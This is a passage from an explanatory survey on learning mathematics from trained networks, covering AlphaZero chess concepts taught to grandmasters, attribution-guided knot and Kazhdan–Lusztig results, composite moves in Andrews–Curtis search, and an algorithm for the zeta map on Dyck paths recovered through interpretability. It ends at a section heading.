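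This is a readable account of where "shorter is closer" fails, and it came from an exhaustive search without a trained network. It doesn't show that the hard cases are unsolvable, since a path could go through longer words or use moves without cancellation.

### Making new moves out of old solutions

People came up with splicing, which is an explicit concept in Asvin G.'s sense. But a program could also look for useful combinations of moves in its own solutions.

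Shehper and colleagues tried the simplest version by adding sequences of moves that often appeared in their agent's solutions to the moves it could choose from. The improvement was modest. Including some very rare sequences as well as common ones helped, as did removing some later. The right combinations could help much more. One known family of composite moves solves AK(2) in two steps, whereas the shortest solution using ordinary moves takes 14.

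*AI-Driven Mathematical Discovery for the Andrews–Curtis Conjecture* describes a system in which a program turns each solution into a Lean proof, a language model looks for patterns in these proofs and states them as theorems, and an agent uses the theorems in its search. Adding the theorems increased the number of solutions and made training more efficient. Over all its runs, the project solved 753 presentations.

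*REFACTOR* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trains a graph network to find the parts of a proof that could be reused as theorems. It uses Metamath, a library in which every proof is a tree of very small steps. Training requires examples of proofs with the useful part marked. To make them, Zhou and colleagues took human proofs that cite a theorem and replaced the citation with that theorem's own proof. They then trained the network to mark the inserted steps.

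A small case shows the idea. The following proof starts from A and "A implies B", and shows that C implies B:

1. A (given)
2. A implies B (given)
3. B (from 1 and 2)
4. B implies (C implies B) (an axiom)
5. C implies B (from 3 and 4)

Steps 4 and 5 would work for any true statement B. On their own, they prove the general theorem that if B is true, then C implies B. With that theorem in the library, the proof goes straight from step 3 to the conclusion. This saves only one step here, but the theorem can save a step in every other proof that uses the same pattern.

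On unseen proofs, the network marked exactly the right steps 19.6% of the time. Many of its other answers were also valid theorems, 1,907 of them new. When Zhou and colleagues ran it on the original Metamath proofs, it found another 16, which were used an average of 733.5 times each in the rewritten library. In a test with a smaller network, the network got almost nothing right without information about how the steps were connected, and nothing at all without the content of the steps.

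The rewriting also helped a separate prover. After training on the rewritten library, it proved 75 more test theorems than the comparison system, and 31% of all its proofs used at least one new theorem. The new theorems are real mathematics, stated in full and checked, and people can use them without understanding the network. But they are shortcuts through existing arguments, so they are unlikely to contain a new idea.

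Poesia and Goodman turned solved problems into tactics instead. Their agent learned school algebra from five sections of the Khan Academy website, starting with only basic axioms. With a learned policy alone, it mastered the first two sections and made almost no progress on the other three. A problem like x + 1 = 10 takes nine small steps, but a teacher would describe only three: subtract 1 from both sides, simplify the left side, and simplify the right side.

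To find actions like "simplify", the agent compares its past solutions using anti-unification, which keeps whatever two expressions have in common and puts a variable wherever they differ. Here is a simplified example with parts of two solutions:

- (x + 5) − 5 → x + (5 − 5) → x + 0 → x
- (x + 2) − 2 → x + (2 − 2) → x + 0 → x

They differ only in the number, so the common pattern is

(x + a) − a → x + (a − a) → x + 0 → x.

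The agent can store this sequence as a tactic and apply it in one step. Later tactics can use earlier ones, so the number of steps saved grows.

Poesia and Goodman estimate that an agent choosing at random would find the shortest solution to x + 1 = 2 about once in 10¹² attempts. If that solution takes nine steps, the agent has on average a 1 in 22 chance of choosing correctly at each step. At the same odds, it would find a three-step solution about once in 10,000 attempts. The real gain from tactics would be smaller, because each new tactic adds an option at every step, but it was enough for the agent to learn to solve all the problems in the five sections.

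The tactics also contained information about how the problems relate. Poesia and Goodman sorted the problems by the dependencies among the tactics, and the result agreed to a significant extent with Khan Academy's order, which the agent had never seen. A second agent learned much faster when it was trained on the problems in the recovered order. However, this experiment tested the order on a program rather than a person, and in a subject that schools already know how to teach.

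## Can concepts found by AlphaZero be taught to people?

Showing that people can learn something taken from a network is harder than showing that a second program can. The best-tested attempt comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Like AlphaProof, it has a policy and a value function that guide a tree search, so a method for extracting strategy from AlphaZero might also work on a network that searches for proofs.

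### Looking for ideas that people already had

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, started with concepts chess players already use. If the network had no trace of those, there would be little hope of understanding the rest of what it had learned. Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, has hand-written functions for concepts such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), so a computer can label any position with them. McGrath and colleagues added 116 functions of their own, such as one that checks whether a player still has both bishops.

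For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a separate probe for every layer of the network and for many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Probes on the raw input and on the untrained network serve as baselines. The first measures how much of a concept can be read directly from the board, and the second measures how much can still be read after the network's random initial weights have transformed the input.

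The probes recovered many of the concepts well, though not perfectly. Accuracy was often low until about 32,000 of the 1 million training steps, then rose quickly. AlphaZero also settled on standard openings around the same time. McGrath and colleagues also fitted its evaluations with a formula that used only the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece. By 128,000 steps, the weights were close to the values that beginners learn, such as 9 pawns for a queen.

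A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Probe accuracy also usually stopped rising about halfway through the layers, which left much of the network unexplained. The later layers may only be choosing a move, or they may compute something that wasn't on the list of concepts.

Learning from a single network is risky because another training run can prefer a different move. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, Black has two replies that many players consider equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly preferred the other reply. Even a faithful explanation of either preference would not tell a player which reply is better.

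### Turning a choice between plans into a vector

McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could learn something new from AlphaZero. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues took up that question in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) and published a journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

They represent a concept as a vector v, with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying the weights by the activations and adding up gives every position a score for the concept. Since nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, Schut and colleagues get their examples from the search. From a given position, AlphaZero's search settles on one line of play and rates others lower. If a concept motivates the chosen plan, positions along the chosen line should score higher than positions along a rejected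 one. So they look for the v that minimises

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and the rejected line. Further rejected lines, including some that branch off a move or two later, add further inequalities. When a plan works by preventing something, the inequalities run the other way. The problem is convex, which means that a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. Minimising the sum favours vectors in which most weights are zero. (A vector of all zeros satisfies the inequalities as written, so a solver needs an extra condition, such as a minimum gap between the two scores.)

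Here is an invented case with three activations and a minimum gap of 1. Suppose the chosen line's activations exceed the rejected line's by 2, 1 and −1 at the first step, and by 2, −1 and 1 at the second. The inequalities are

2v₁ + v₂ − v₃ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ − v₂ + v₃ ≥ 1.

Adding them gives v₁ ≥ ½, so the smallest solution is (½, 0, 0). All the weight goes to the one activation that is higher in the chosen line both times.

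The real layers have 16,384 activations, and one position supplies relatively few inequalities. Some vector will almost always satisfy them, so finding one is little evidence that it represents a useful concept. Schut and colleagues expect many of their vectors to describe familiar ideas or to fit only the position they came from. To make new concepts more likely, they searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero, about 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. AlphaZero learned whatever distinguishes these versions late in its training.

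### Teaching another network first

They then looked for prototypes of each concept, which are other positions where the same vector v scores the chosen line above a rejected one at every step. They used these prototypes to teach a student network.

The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, the latest one whose top move matched the final network's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. It could therefore play chess but presumably hadn't learned the concept. Schut and colleagues trained it to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that training on its prototypes improved the student's performance on prototypes it hadn't seen. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

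With the surviving concepts, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training would have. But students trained on prototypes outperformed students trained on random positions even when both were tested on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be more instructive in general, whatever concept they share. Training on the prototypes of a different concept would have been a stricter control.

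The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varies. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed its vector better than the human ones did, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The filter detects concepts that are rare in human games, but people may still know them. A grandmaster may understand a plan and avoid it because it is too risky to play against the clock.

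### Four grandmasters

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

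| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%.

In one puzzle, White can develop a bishop to e3, a natural move and the one the grandmaster chose. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king. In the line from AlphaZero's search, White can then sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not on h6.

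In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice next to White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term aims, but concede that it is not immediately clear what the two examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

### Did they learn the concepts?

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that four people is a tiny sample and call the study a proof of concept. They wanted players at the frontier of human knowledge, and there are very few of them.

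They also report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. A standard error that small is inconsistent with the published counts. Performance rose on eight concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Any set of whole-number changes that fits these counts has a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is still about 2.7 times that, but this calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent when they come from only four people. A cruder check uses only the direction of the changes. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18.

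The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Splitting the puzzles randomly between the two tests guards against a deliberately easier second test, but with so few puzzles the second could still have been easier by chance. Even a real improvement might have little to do with the concepts, because a player who has seen a dozen solutions might just have learned that the answer is usually a quiet move that looks wrong. Schut and colleagues accept that this kind of priming could explain part of the gain, but reply that it should affect top players less than weaker ones because top players routinely look for non-obvious moves. That is reasonable, but the player who improved most had solved none of the first 12 puzzles, and a hint about the type of answer could have helped that player a lot.

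Memorising positions is a less likely explanation, because the final puzzles were new. Practice on similar positions is harder to rule out. A better design would teach each player half of the concepts and test all of them. Improvement on the untaught half would measure practice and priming, and any extra improvement on the taught half would be evidence that teaching the concepts helped. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess-teaching experiment with a related control. Learners received recommended moves with no explanation, an empty placebo explanation or a useful one, and then took a test. The tactics were basic, and people wrote the explanations.

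Experts may also learn from strong programs without anyone extracting a concept. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. In professional games this tension peaked in 2016–2019, just after the program AlphaGo beat a top player, and has since stayed above its old level, closer to that of neural engines. The rise began around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker, so AlphaGo can't be the whole cause. But professionals now train with these engines, and studying their moves may have changed how people play. The grandmasters in the chess study also learned by looking at a program's moves. It is unknown whether the positions chosen with concept vectors taught them more than an equal number of AlphaZero's other surprising moves would have.

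### From puzzles to definitions

Much of the method would carry over to mathematics, since AlphaProof's search tree also has chosen and rejected branches. But a tactic can split a goal into several subgoals that all need proofs, and Chen and Jiang explain that the search then works first on the subgoal that looks hardest. Because of this splitting, a plan is a tree rather than a single line, so the inequalities would have to compare whole branches.

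The Andrews–Curtis game would be easier to start with, since a solution is one sequence of moves. Researchers could contrast the detours of Fagan and colleagues' agent with the steps greedy search would have taken from the same presentations. They could then use the resulting vectors to find other presentations that need a similar detour. The novelty filter would be harder to reproduce, because the game has no archive of human play comparable to grandmaster chess records.

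The teachability test carries over to mathematics particularly well because it requires only an earlier checkpoint of the network, some practice problems and some unseen ones. It is also stricter than a probe, because the concept has to help with new problems. But passing the test isn't enough in mathematics, because a concept can pass without anyone being able to say what it is.

A chess idea only has to suggest moves that work, but a mathematical concept also has to appear in statements that people can prove. The number of bridges at a landmass is a useful concept partly because of the theorem that no route crosses every bridge exactly once if more than two landmasses have an odd number of bridges. "Positions that score highly on this vector" is precise in a sense, but it gives a prover nothing to reason from, because it refers to one network's activations and another training run would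 need a different vector.

Asvin G. argues that once a concept has a name and a definition, other people can combine it with their own concepts, which they can't do with one that exists only in a network's weights. He also thinks that people become fluent in mathematics mostly through examples, so a set of prototypes could be a good way to begin. Someone would still have to define the concept, and even the people who discovered the chess concept above struggled to do that.

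No one seems to have published an attempt in 2025 or 2026 to apply the whole method of Schut and colleagues to mathematics. The closest counterpart to the earlier probing work is *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, which trained small networks to predict the result of combining two elements of a group. Linear probes could detect whether both elements belonged to certain subgroups, although the training data didn't label subgroups. For one of the two network types this is weak evidence, since a probe could read the same information directly from the input. The networks showed modest signs of commutativity, the rule that the order of the two elements doesn't matter, but the tests found no sign that they treated the identity element as special. When an element g was missing from the training data, no network reliably predicted that combining it with the identity gives g.

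Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, used vectors to improve provers rather than to teach people. They took a network's average activations on proof steps with informal reasoning added, subtracted its averages on the same steps without that reasoning, and added the resulting vector to its activations while it wrote Lean proofs. On a benchmark of competition problems, one prover's success rate rose from 48.2% to 66.4%, while two others gained 1.5 and 3.7 percentage points. They chose in advance what the vector should represent, so even the large gain doesn't reveal a new idea.

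*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) treats concepts as definitions from the start, so there is no vector to translate into words. Its system works from data on polyhedra, with only linear algebra as background knowledge. New definitions lead to questions, and attempts at proof lead to better definitions. The experiments test whether the system can recover notions that mathematicians find interesting. Success is harder to measure with this approach, because there is no agreed test of whether a new definition is interesting.

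## Has explaining a trained predictor led to new theorems?

Some networks predict one fact about a mathematical object from others, rather than choosing steps in a search. A predictor is in some ways easier to learn from than a search policy. If it does much better than chance on examples it hasn't seen, the facts must be related, at least across the population the examples came from, and a person can try to state the relationship as a theorem. A policy's preference for one move is a weaker clue, because it can depend on the rewards, the search budget and the training problems. Success with predictors therefore shows that interpreting a network can lead to mathematics, but is only indirect evidence about search strategies.

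*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure for using a trained predictor to find theorems. A mathematician suspects that some quantities X are related to another quantity Y. A computer generates many examples, and a network learns to predict Y from X. If the network predicts Y better than chance, attribution shows which parts of X its predictions depend on. The mathematician uses this to propose a formula, then tests it and tries to prove it.

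Their toy example is Euler's formula for convex polyhedra. Suppose a network learns to predict the number of faces from the numbers of vertices and edges, the volume and the surface area. Attribution should then give high scores only to vertices and edges, which would point towards the rule that faces = edges − vertices + 2. (For a cube, 12 − 8 + 2 = 6.)

### The signature of a knot

A knot is a closed loop in space, and a knot invariant is a quantity that stays the same however one bends or stretches the loop. The space around most knots has a natural hyperbolic geometry, and some invariants are volumes or lengths measured in it. The signature, written σ, is a whole-number invariant that comes from algebra. Topologists knew that it carries important information about a knot but didn't know of any connection with hyperbolic geometry.

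Davies and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 300 units to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. On unseen knots it gave the exact signature 78% of the time, against 25% for a baseline, and it was never off by more than 2. They then scored each measurement xᵢ by

rᵢ = the average, over all examples, of |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

where L is the network's error on an example. A high score means that a small change in the measurement has a large effect on the error.

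Three numbers stood out, all describing the shape of a torus that surrounds the knot. This torus can be cut open and laid flat as a parallelogram whose sides are given by two complex numbers, μ and λ. The side μ corresponds to a small loop around the strand (a meridian), and λ to a loop that runs alongside the whole knot (a longitude). λ is real by convention, so the three numbers are λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A second network given only these three numbers did as well as the first.

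The mathematicians on the team worked out how to combine the three numbers. They defined the natural slope of a knot K as

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ),

where Re means the real part. For example, let μ = 1 + i and λ = 8. Then λ/μ = 4 − 4i, so the slope is 4. To see what this measures, imagine leaving the meridian at a right angle and walking straight across the torus until you meet it again. You will have travelled one longitude minus some multiple of the meridian, and the slope is that multiple. Here the walk is 8 − 4(1 + i) = 4 − 4i, which is indeed at right angles to 1 + i.

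The signature is roughly half the slope, so a knot with these invented measurements would probably have signature 2. A linear model that used only the slope also reached 78%, a much better result than that of TrueDegree, which kept only part of its agent's advantage. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the network was computing the slope, since it and the linear model could make different mistakes, but this hardly matters for a theorem about knots.

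### A conjecture that failed

Davies and colleagues first conjectured that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂,

where vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot. This agreed with large collections of data, which included about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings.

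The conjecture was false. To look for exceptions, the researchers built about 36,000 knots from braids in which neighbouring strands twist around each other several times, and found counterexamples of this form. These knots are unlike those in the other collections, so good results on those collections did not show that the conjecture would fail here.

They then proved a weaker statement. There is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

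|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³.

Here inj(K) is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed geodesic. Davies and colleagues' data show that c must be at least 0.23392, and they think 0.3 might be enough. With c = 0.3 and a volume of 10, the upper limit on the difference is 24 for an injectivity radius of 0.5, which is already loose, and 3,000 for a radius of 0.1, which is useless. They report that the radius rarely gets very small in practice, and they also prove a version that uses short geodesics instead of the radius.

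The theorem has consequences for other questions in topology. For instance, it links a knot's natural slope to the complexity of surfaces in four-dimensional space that have the knot as their edge.

The network provided evidence that a relationship existed and a ranking of the measurements by importance. The ranking helped first with its top three measurements and again with the injectivity radius, which was among the next most important. The mathematicians chose the invariants to compare, found the ratio, built the counterexamples and wrote the proof.

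### Did it need deep learning?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) that the paper overstated the role of deep learning. For the knot result, he thought a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough.

The formula partly supports both sides. Since λ is real, the slope equals λ Re(μ)/|μ|², which is not a weighted sum of the three measurements, so a linear regression on the original measurements could have missed much of the pattern. But there were only about a dozen measurements, and a plot of the signature against the real part of μ, coloured by λ, already shows part of the relationship. Other flexible methods would probably have found the pattern too, and a far smaller Kolmogorov–Arnold network later identified the same measurements.

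Davis is probably right that this problem didn't need a deep network. But whatever model is used, someone still has to interpret it, turning the finding that these three numbers predict the signature into a formula with a geometric meaning. The case for a deep network is stronger when the input is a huge graph, as in the other problem Davies and colleagues studied.

### A polynomial and an unlabelled graph

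A Bruhat graph has an arrow from one permutation to another when swapping two numbers in the first, so that the larger comes before the smaller, gives the second. For permutations of 1, 2 and 3, arrows lead from 123 to 213, 132 and 321, from both 213 and 132 to both 231 and 312, and from each of those to 321. The part of the graph between two permutations is a Bruhat interval, and its length is the number of steps in the longest route between them. The interval from 123 to 321 has length 3.

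Every such pair of permutations has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial. For 123 and 321 it is 1, and for 021435 and 240513 it is 1 + 2q + q². These polynomials matter in representation theory, the study of linear symmetry, and describe how certain geometric spaces fail to be smooth. People normally calculate them step by step from the permutations. In the 1980s Lusztig and Dyer independently conjectured that the graph alone determines the polynomial, even with the names of the permutations erased. This is the combinatorial invariance conjecture. Its full version covers all Coxeter groups, which are groups generated by reflections and include the groups of permutations.

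The graphs are too big to study by eye. With nine numbers, the largest interval has 362,880 nodes. Davies and colleagues trained a network that passes messages along the arrows to predict each coefficient of the polynomial. For each node, the network received only the number of arrows going in and out and the node's place in the graph. The predictions were reasonably accurate, and they improved when the researchers presented the graph as a smaller subgraph suggested by earlier theory.

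For the attribution step, they marked roughly the top 1% of nodes by how much their inputs affected the network's error. They then put the erased labels back and examined which swaps the arrows between marked nodes represented. Swaps involving the smallest or largest number appeared more often than in the intervals as a whole, and swaps of neighbouring numbers such as 3 and 4 appeared less often. The pattern held over ten retrainings. This is striking because the network never had the labels, and nobody can recover them from the bare graph.

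The mathematicians had expected swaps of neighbouring numbers to behave differently, because the definition of the polynomials treats them differently. They knew of no similar reason for the smallest and largest numbers to be special, and looking for one led them to a way of splitting the interval in two.

In the three-number graph, for example, the permutations that keep 1 in first place are 123 and 132, which form a copy of the graph for two numbers. From 132, the arrows that move the 1 lead to 312 and 231, which both lead to 321. These four permutations form a square, a two-dimensional hypercube. In general, one part of the interval looks like an interval for one fewer number, and the arrows leaving it span hypercubes.

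Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2022) give the details of this hypercube decomposition in *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* and prove a formula that calculates the polynomial from the two parts, using polynomials already known for smaller intervals. The formula was new, but it didn't settle the conjecture. Finding the decomposition requires knowing which arrows move the smallest number, and, as the 2021 preprint points out, a formula that settled the conjecture couldn't use that information.

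Hypercube decompositions offered a possible way round this, because they can be recognised in an unlabelled graph. A graph can have several, and Davies and colleagues report that every one gave the right polynomial in further tests, which covered all of the roughly 3 million intervals for permutations of up to seven numbers and more than 130,000 for eight and nine. They conjectured that any hypercube decomposition gives the right polynomial. If so, one could compute the polynomial from the unlabelled graph alone, and invariance would follow for permutations.

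Davis accepted that deep learning played a much larger role here than in the knot result, but he thought its use was not very different in kind from what experimental mathematicians had done with computers for decades. That description seems fair. The network showed that the graph contained usable information and drew attention to one class of arrows. People recognised the hypercubes, found the formula and proved it. The stronger conjecture came later, from ordinary computer checks.

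### What became of the hypercubes

The formula gave specialists a new way to approach an old problem, but they made only partial progress with it. *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals* (2024) explains one obstacle. Two intervals can have identical graphs but different standard decompositions, which use the labels, so proving results about the standard decomposition isn't enough.

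*A note on Combinatorial Invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials* (2024) reduced the problem to a conjecture purely about graphs. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) continued that work and noted that invariance for permutations would follow if the graph conjecture held for every hypercube decomposition. Hypercubes also helped prove invariance for elementary intervals, a result that extends an older one about intervals that start at the identity permutation.

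Meanwhile, researchers using a separate approach proved invariance for permutations up to length 10 by sorting the paths through an interval into classes. Before the network, a computer check had reached length 8.

Barkley, Gaetz and Lam (2026), in *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, settled one coefficient for every Coxeter group. Their method is simple enough to try on the three-number graph. Choose some arrows and ignore their directions. Whenever the chosen set contains two adjacent sides of a four-sided loop, add the other two sides, and keep going. Let g be the smallest number of arrows from which this rule eventually fills in the whole graph. The theorem is that

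coefficient of q = (number of elements one step below the top) − g.

In the three-number graph, the arrows 123→213 and 213→231 are enough to generate all the others. The loop through 132 gives two more arrows, the loop through 321 gives another two, and loops through 312 give the remaining three. A single arrow generates no others, so g = 2. Two permutations, 231 and 312, are one step below 321, so the coefficient is 2 − 2 = 0. For the interval from 1234 to 4231, four permutations are one step below the top and g = 3, so the coefficient is 4 − 3 = 1. Once the graph is drawn, both coefficients can be calculated without knowing which permutation each point represents.

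This proof extended ideas of Dyer and Patimo and did not use hypercube decompositions. But according to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz*, the approach pioneered by Williamson and his DeepMind collaborators generated a lot of excitement, and Barkley and Gaetz had worked on the conjecture together since 2022. The network may have helped indirectly by making an old problem look approachable again, though that kind of influence is hard to measure.

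### OpenAI announces a proof

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an unreleased internal model. One manuscript, listed in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), presents a proof of the full combinatorial invariance conjecture. OpenAI says the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and warns that some results without a Lean version could have issues. *PatternMiner* regards the conjecture as resolved and its own partial result, on intervals of length 13, as superseded.

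It is unclear whether hypercube decompositions played any part in the proof. Several specialists have cited it as an announced or claimed proof, but they mention only its conclusion. The 2021 conjecture is stronger than invariance for permutations, so a proof of invariance could leave open whether every hypercube decomposition gives the right polynomial.

That question still matters because knowing that a graph determines a polynomial doesn't tell us how to compute the polynomial from the graph. *Polytopal invariance for Lusztig's q-weight multiplicities* (Libedinsky, 2026) notes that a proof of invariance has been announced, but describes a direct definition from the graph's order structure as still wide open. *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (Caselli and Marietti, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs only the unlabelled structure, but it covers a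 limited family of intervals. The hypercube conjecture came from interpreting the network, and a proof of it would give a recipe for every interval of permutations. The conjecture it was meant to solve doesn't require such a recipe.

In *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) study a stronger conjecture about the classes of paths mentioned above. The conjecture is that the structure of each class determines how many of its paths are increasing, meaning that their swaps appear in a certain fixed order. They prove that the structure always determines whether exactly one path is increasing. The full conjecture is open for Weyl groups, an important family of Coxeter groups, and false for some Coxeter groups outside that family.

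Language models contributed to this recent work much more directly than the 2021 network did. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 together suggested one of Esposito and colleagues' theorems and its proof. Libedinsky gave Claude Fable 5 little more than the statement of his main theorem, and it produced a three-page argument that he corrected and expanded into a full paper. In both cases, people could read the models' mathematics directly, without looking at activations or computing attribution scores.

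### Quivers and their mutations

Another predictor came from a problem closer to search. A quiver is a set of points joined by arrows. Mutating it at a point k means adding an arrow from i to j for every route i→k→j, reversing all the arrows at k, and then cancelling any pair of opposite arrows. For example, mutating 1→2→3 at point 2 adds 1→3 and reverses the other two arrows, giving the triangle 1→3→2→1. Mutating at 2 again restores the original.

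As in the Andrews–Curtis game, it can be hard to tell whether a sequence of moves leads from one quiver to another. A characterisation would remove the need to search, since one could tell a quiver's class by inspecting it.

In *Machines and Mathematical Mutations*, He et al. (2025) trained a graph network to classify quivers and used explanation methods to study its decisions. Its internal activations let them reconstruct the known criteria for type D, the class of a chain of points that forks at one end. The network had not been trained explicitly on those criteria. They also found criteria for type D̃, where the chain forks at both ends, and describe this as an independent discovery.

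The type D result is a useful check because the answer was already known. For type D̃, the researchers took clues from the network about which parts of a quiver matter and turned them into precise conditions. Those conditions can replace a search through mutations, but the network they came from had learned to recognise the classes rather than to choose the next mutation.

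## Can an algorithm be read from a network's internal computation?

Davies and colleagues used attribution to find which three measurements of a knot mattered, but had to work out themselves how to combine them. Following a network's computation from input to output might reveal the whole procedure. Researchers had already done this with small networks that do modular addition or multiply elements of a group. The next test was a map between lattice paths. Mathematicians already knew how to compute it, but there might be another method.

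### Paths, levels and the zeta map

A Dyck path is a walk of n steps up and n steps down that never goes below its starting height. With 1 for up and 0 for down, 110010 is a Dyck path, but 100110 is not, because its third step goes below the start. The level of a position is the height after the step at that position, so the levels of 110010 are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0. There are five Dyck paths for n = 3 and 742,900 for n = 13.

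The area of a path is the sum of the heights from which its up steps start. In 110010 these heights are 0, 1 and 0, so the area is 1. A second number, dinv, counts the pairs of up steps in which the earlier step starts at the same height as the later one or one unit higher. For this path, dinv is 2. A third number, bounce, comes from the route of a ball that bounces between the path and the ground.

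Haglund and Haiman found two formulas for the q,t-Catalan numbers, a family of polynomials. One sums q^dinv · t^area over all Dyck paths, and the other sums q^area · t^bounce. They agree because Haglund's zeta map matches each path with one whose area equals the first path's dinv and whose bounce equals the first path's area. For example, it sends 110010, which has dinv 2, to 110100, whose up steps start at heights 0, 1 and 1, giving an area of 2.

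People already had algorithms for this map. One of them starts from the list of heights at which the up steps begin. For k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, it scans the list from left to right, writing 0 for each entry equal to k − 1 and 1 for each entry equal to k. For the list 0, 1, 0, the successive scans produce 11, 010 and 0, which are joined to give 110100.

### A network small enough to read

Huang, Jackson and Lee (2025), in *From Black Box to Bijection*, trained transformers to compute the zeta map of a given path. A network with four encoder layers and four decoder layers was right more than 99% of the time for each n from 11 to 16. They then reduced the network to one encoder layer, one decoder layer and a single attention head, with 339,716 parameters. Trained on paths with n = 13, it was still almost always right, so they chose it for study.

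The encoder turns each position of the input into a list of numbers, and the decoder writes the output one symbol at a time. At every step, a part of the decoder called cross-attention gives each input position a weight. A weight near zero means the decoder takes almost nothing directly from that position. Huang, Jackson and Lee plotted the weights and saw three patterns. When writing the first symbol, the decoder concentrated its weight on the positions with the highest level. At every step, it gave almost no weight to positions that held a 1. After attending to a 0 at a high level, it often moved to the next 0 on the right, which is one level lower.

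They tested the second pattern by blocking all cross-attention to the 1s, which reduced accuracy by only 1.5%. Their fuller account, *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, also reports that a linear probe recovered the levels from the encoder's activations with 84% accuracy.

### The scaffolding map

These clues led them to an algorithm they call the scaffolding map. It starts from the peaks, the positions where a 1 is followed by a 0, and moves markers away from them.

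1. Begin at the highest level that has a peak.
2. Make a queue of all the marked positions and all the peaks at the current level, from right to left, and write down the symbols at those positions.
3. Move each marker on a 0 one place to the right and each marker on a 1 one place to the left. Remove a marker if it would land on the other symbol or leave the word.
4. For each peak at the current level, put a new marker on the 0 to its right, and another on the position to its left if that holds a 1.
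5. Go down one level and repeat from step 2 until the output is as long as the input.

In 110010, the peaks are position 2, at level 2, and position 5, at level 1.

| Level | Queue of positions | Symbols written | Markers for the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3, 1 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 6, 4 |
| 0 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | none |

The output is 110100, as before. Huang, Jackson and Lee trained their network only on paths with n = 13, but they proved that, for paths of every length, the scaffolding map gives the zeta map's output reversed, with 0s and 1s swapped. This difference comes from a convention in the software that generated the training data. Reversing 110100 and swapping its 0s and 1s gives 110100 again.

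Their proof compares the algorithm with the recipe based on starting heights, level by level. We can also follow the markers directly. Every 1 is part of a climb to a peak, and every 0 is part of a descent from one. A marker moving away from a peak goes down one level with each step, so it reaches each position just as the algorithm reaches that position's level. The queue therefore lists every position at the current level, from right to left.

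### A known order and a new route

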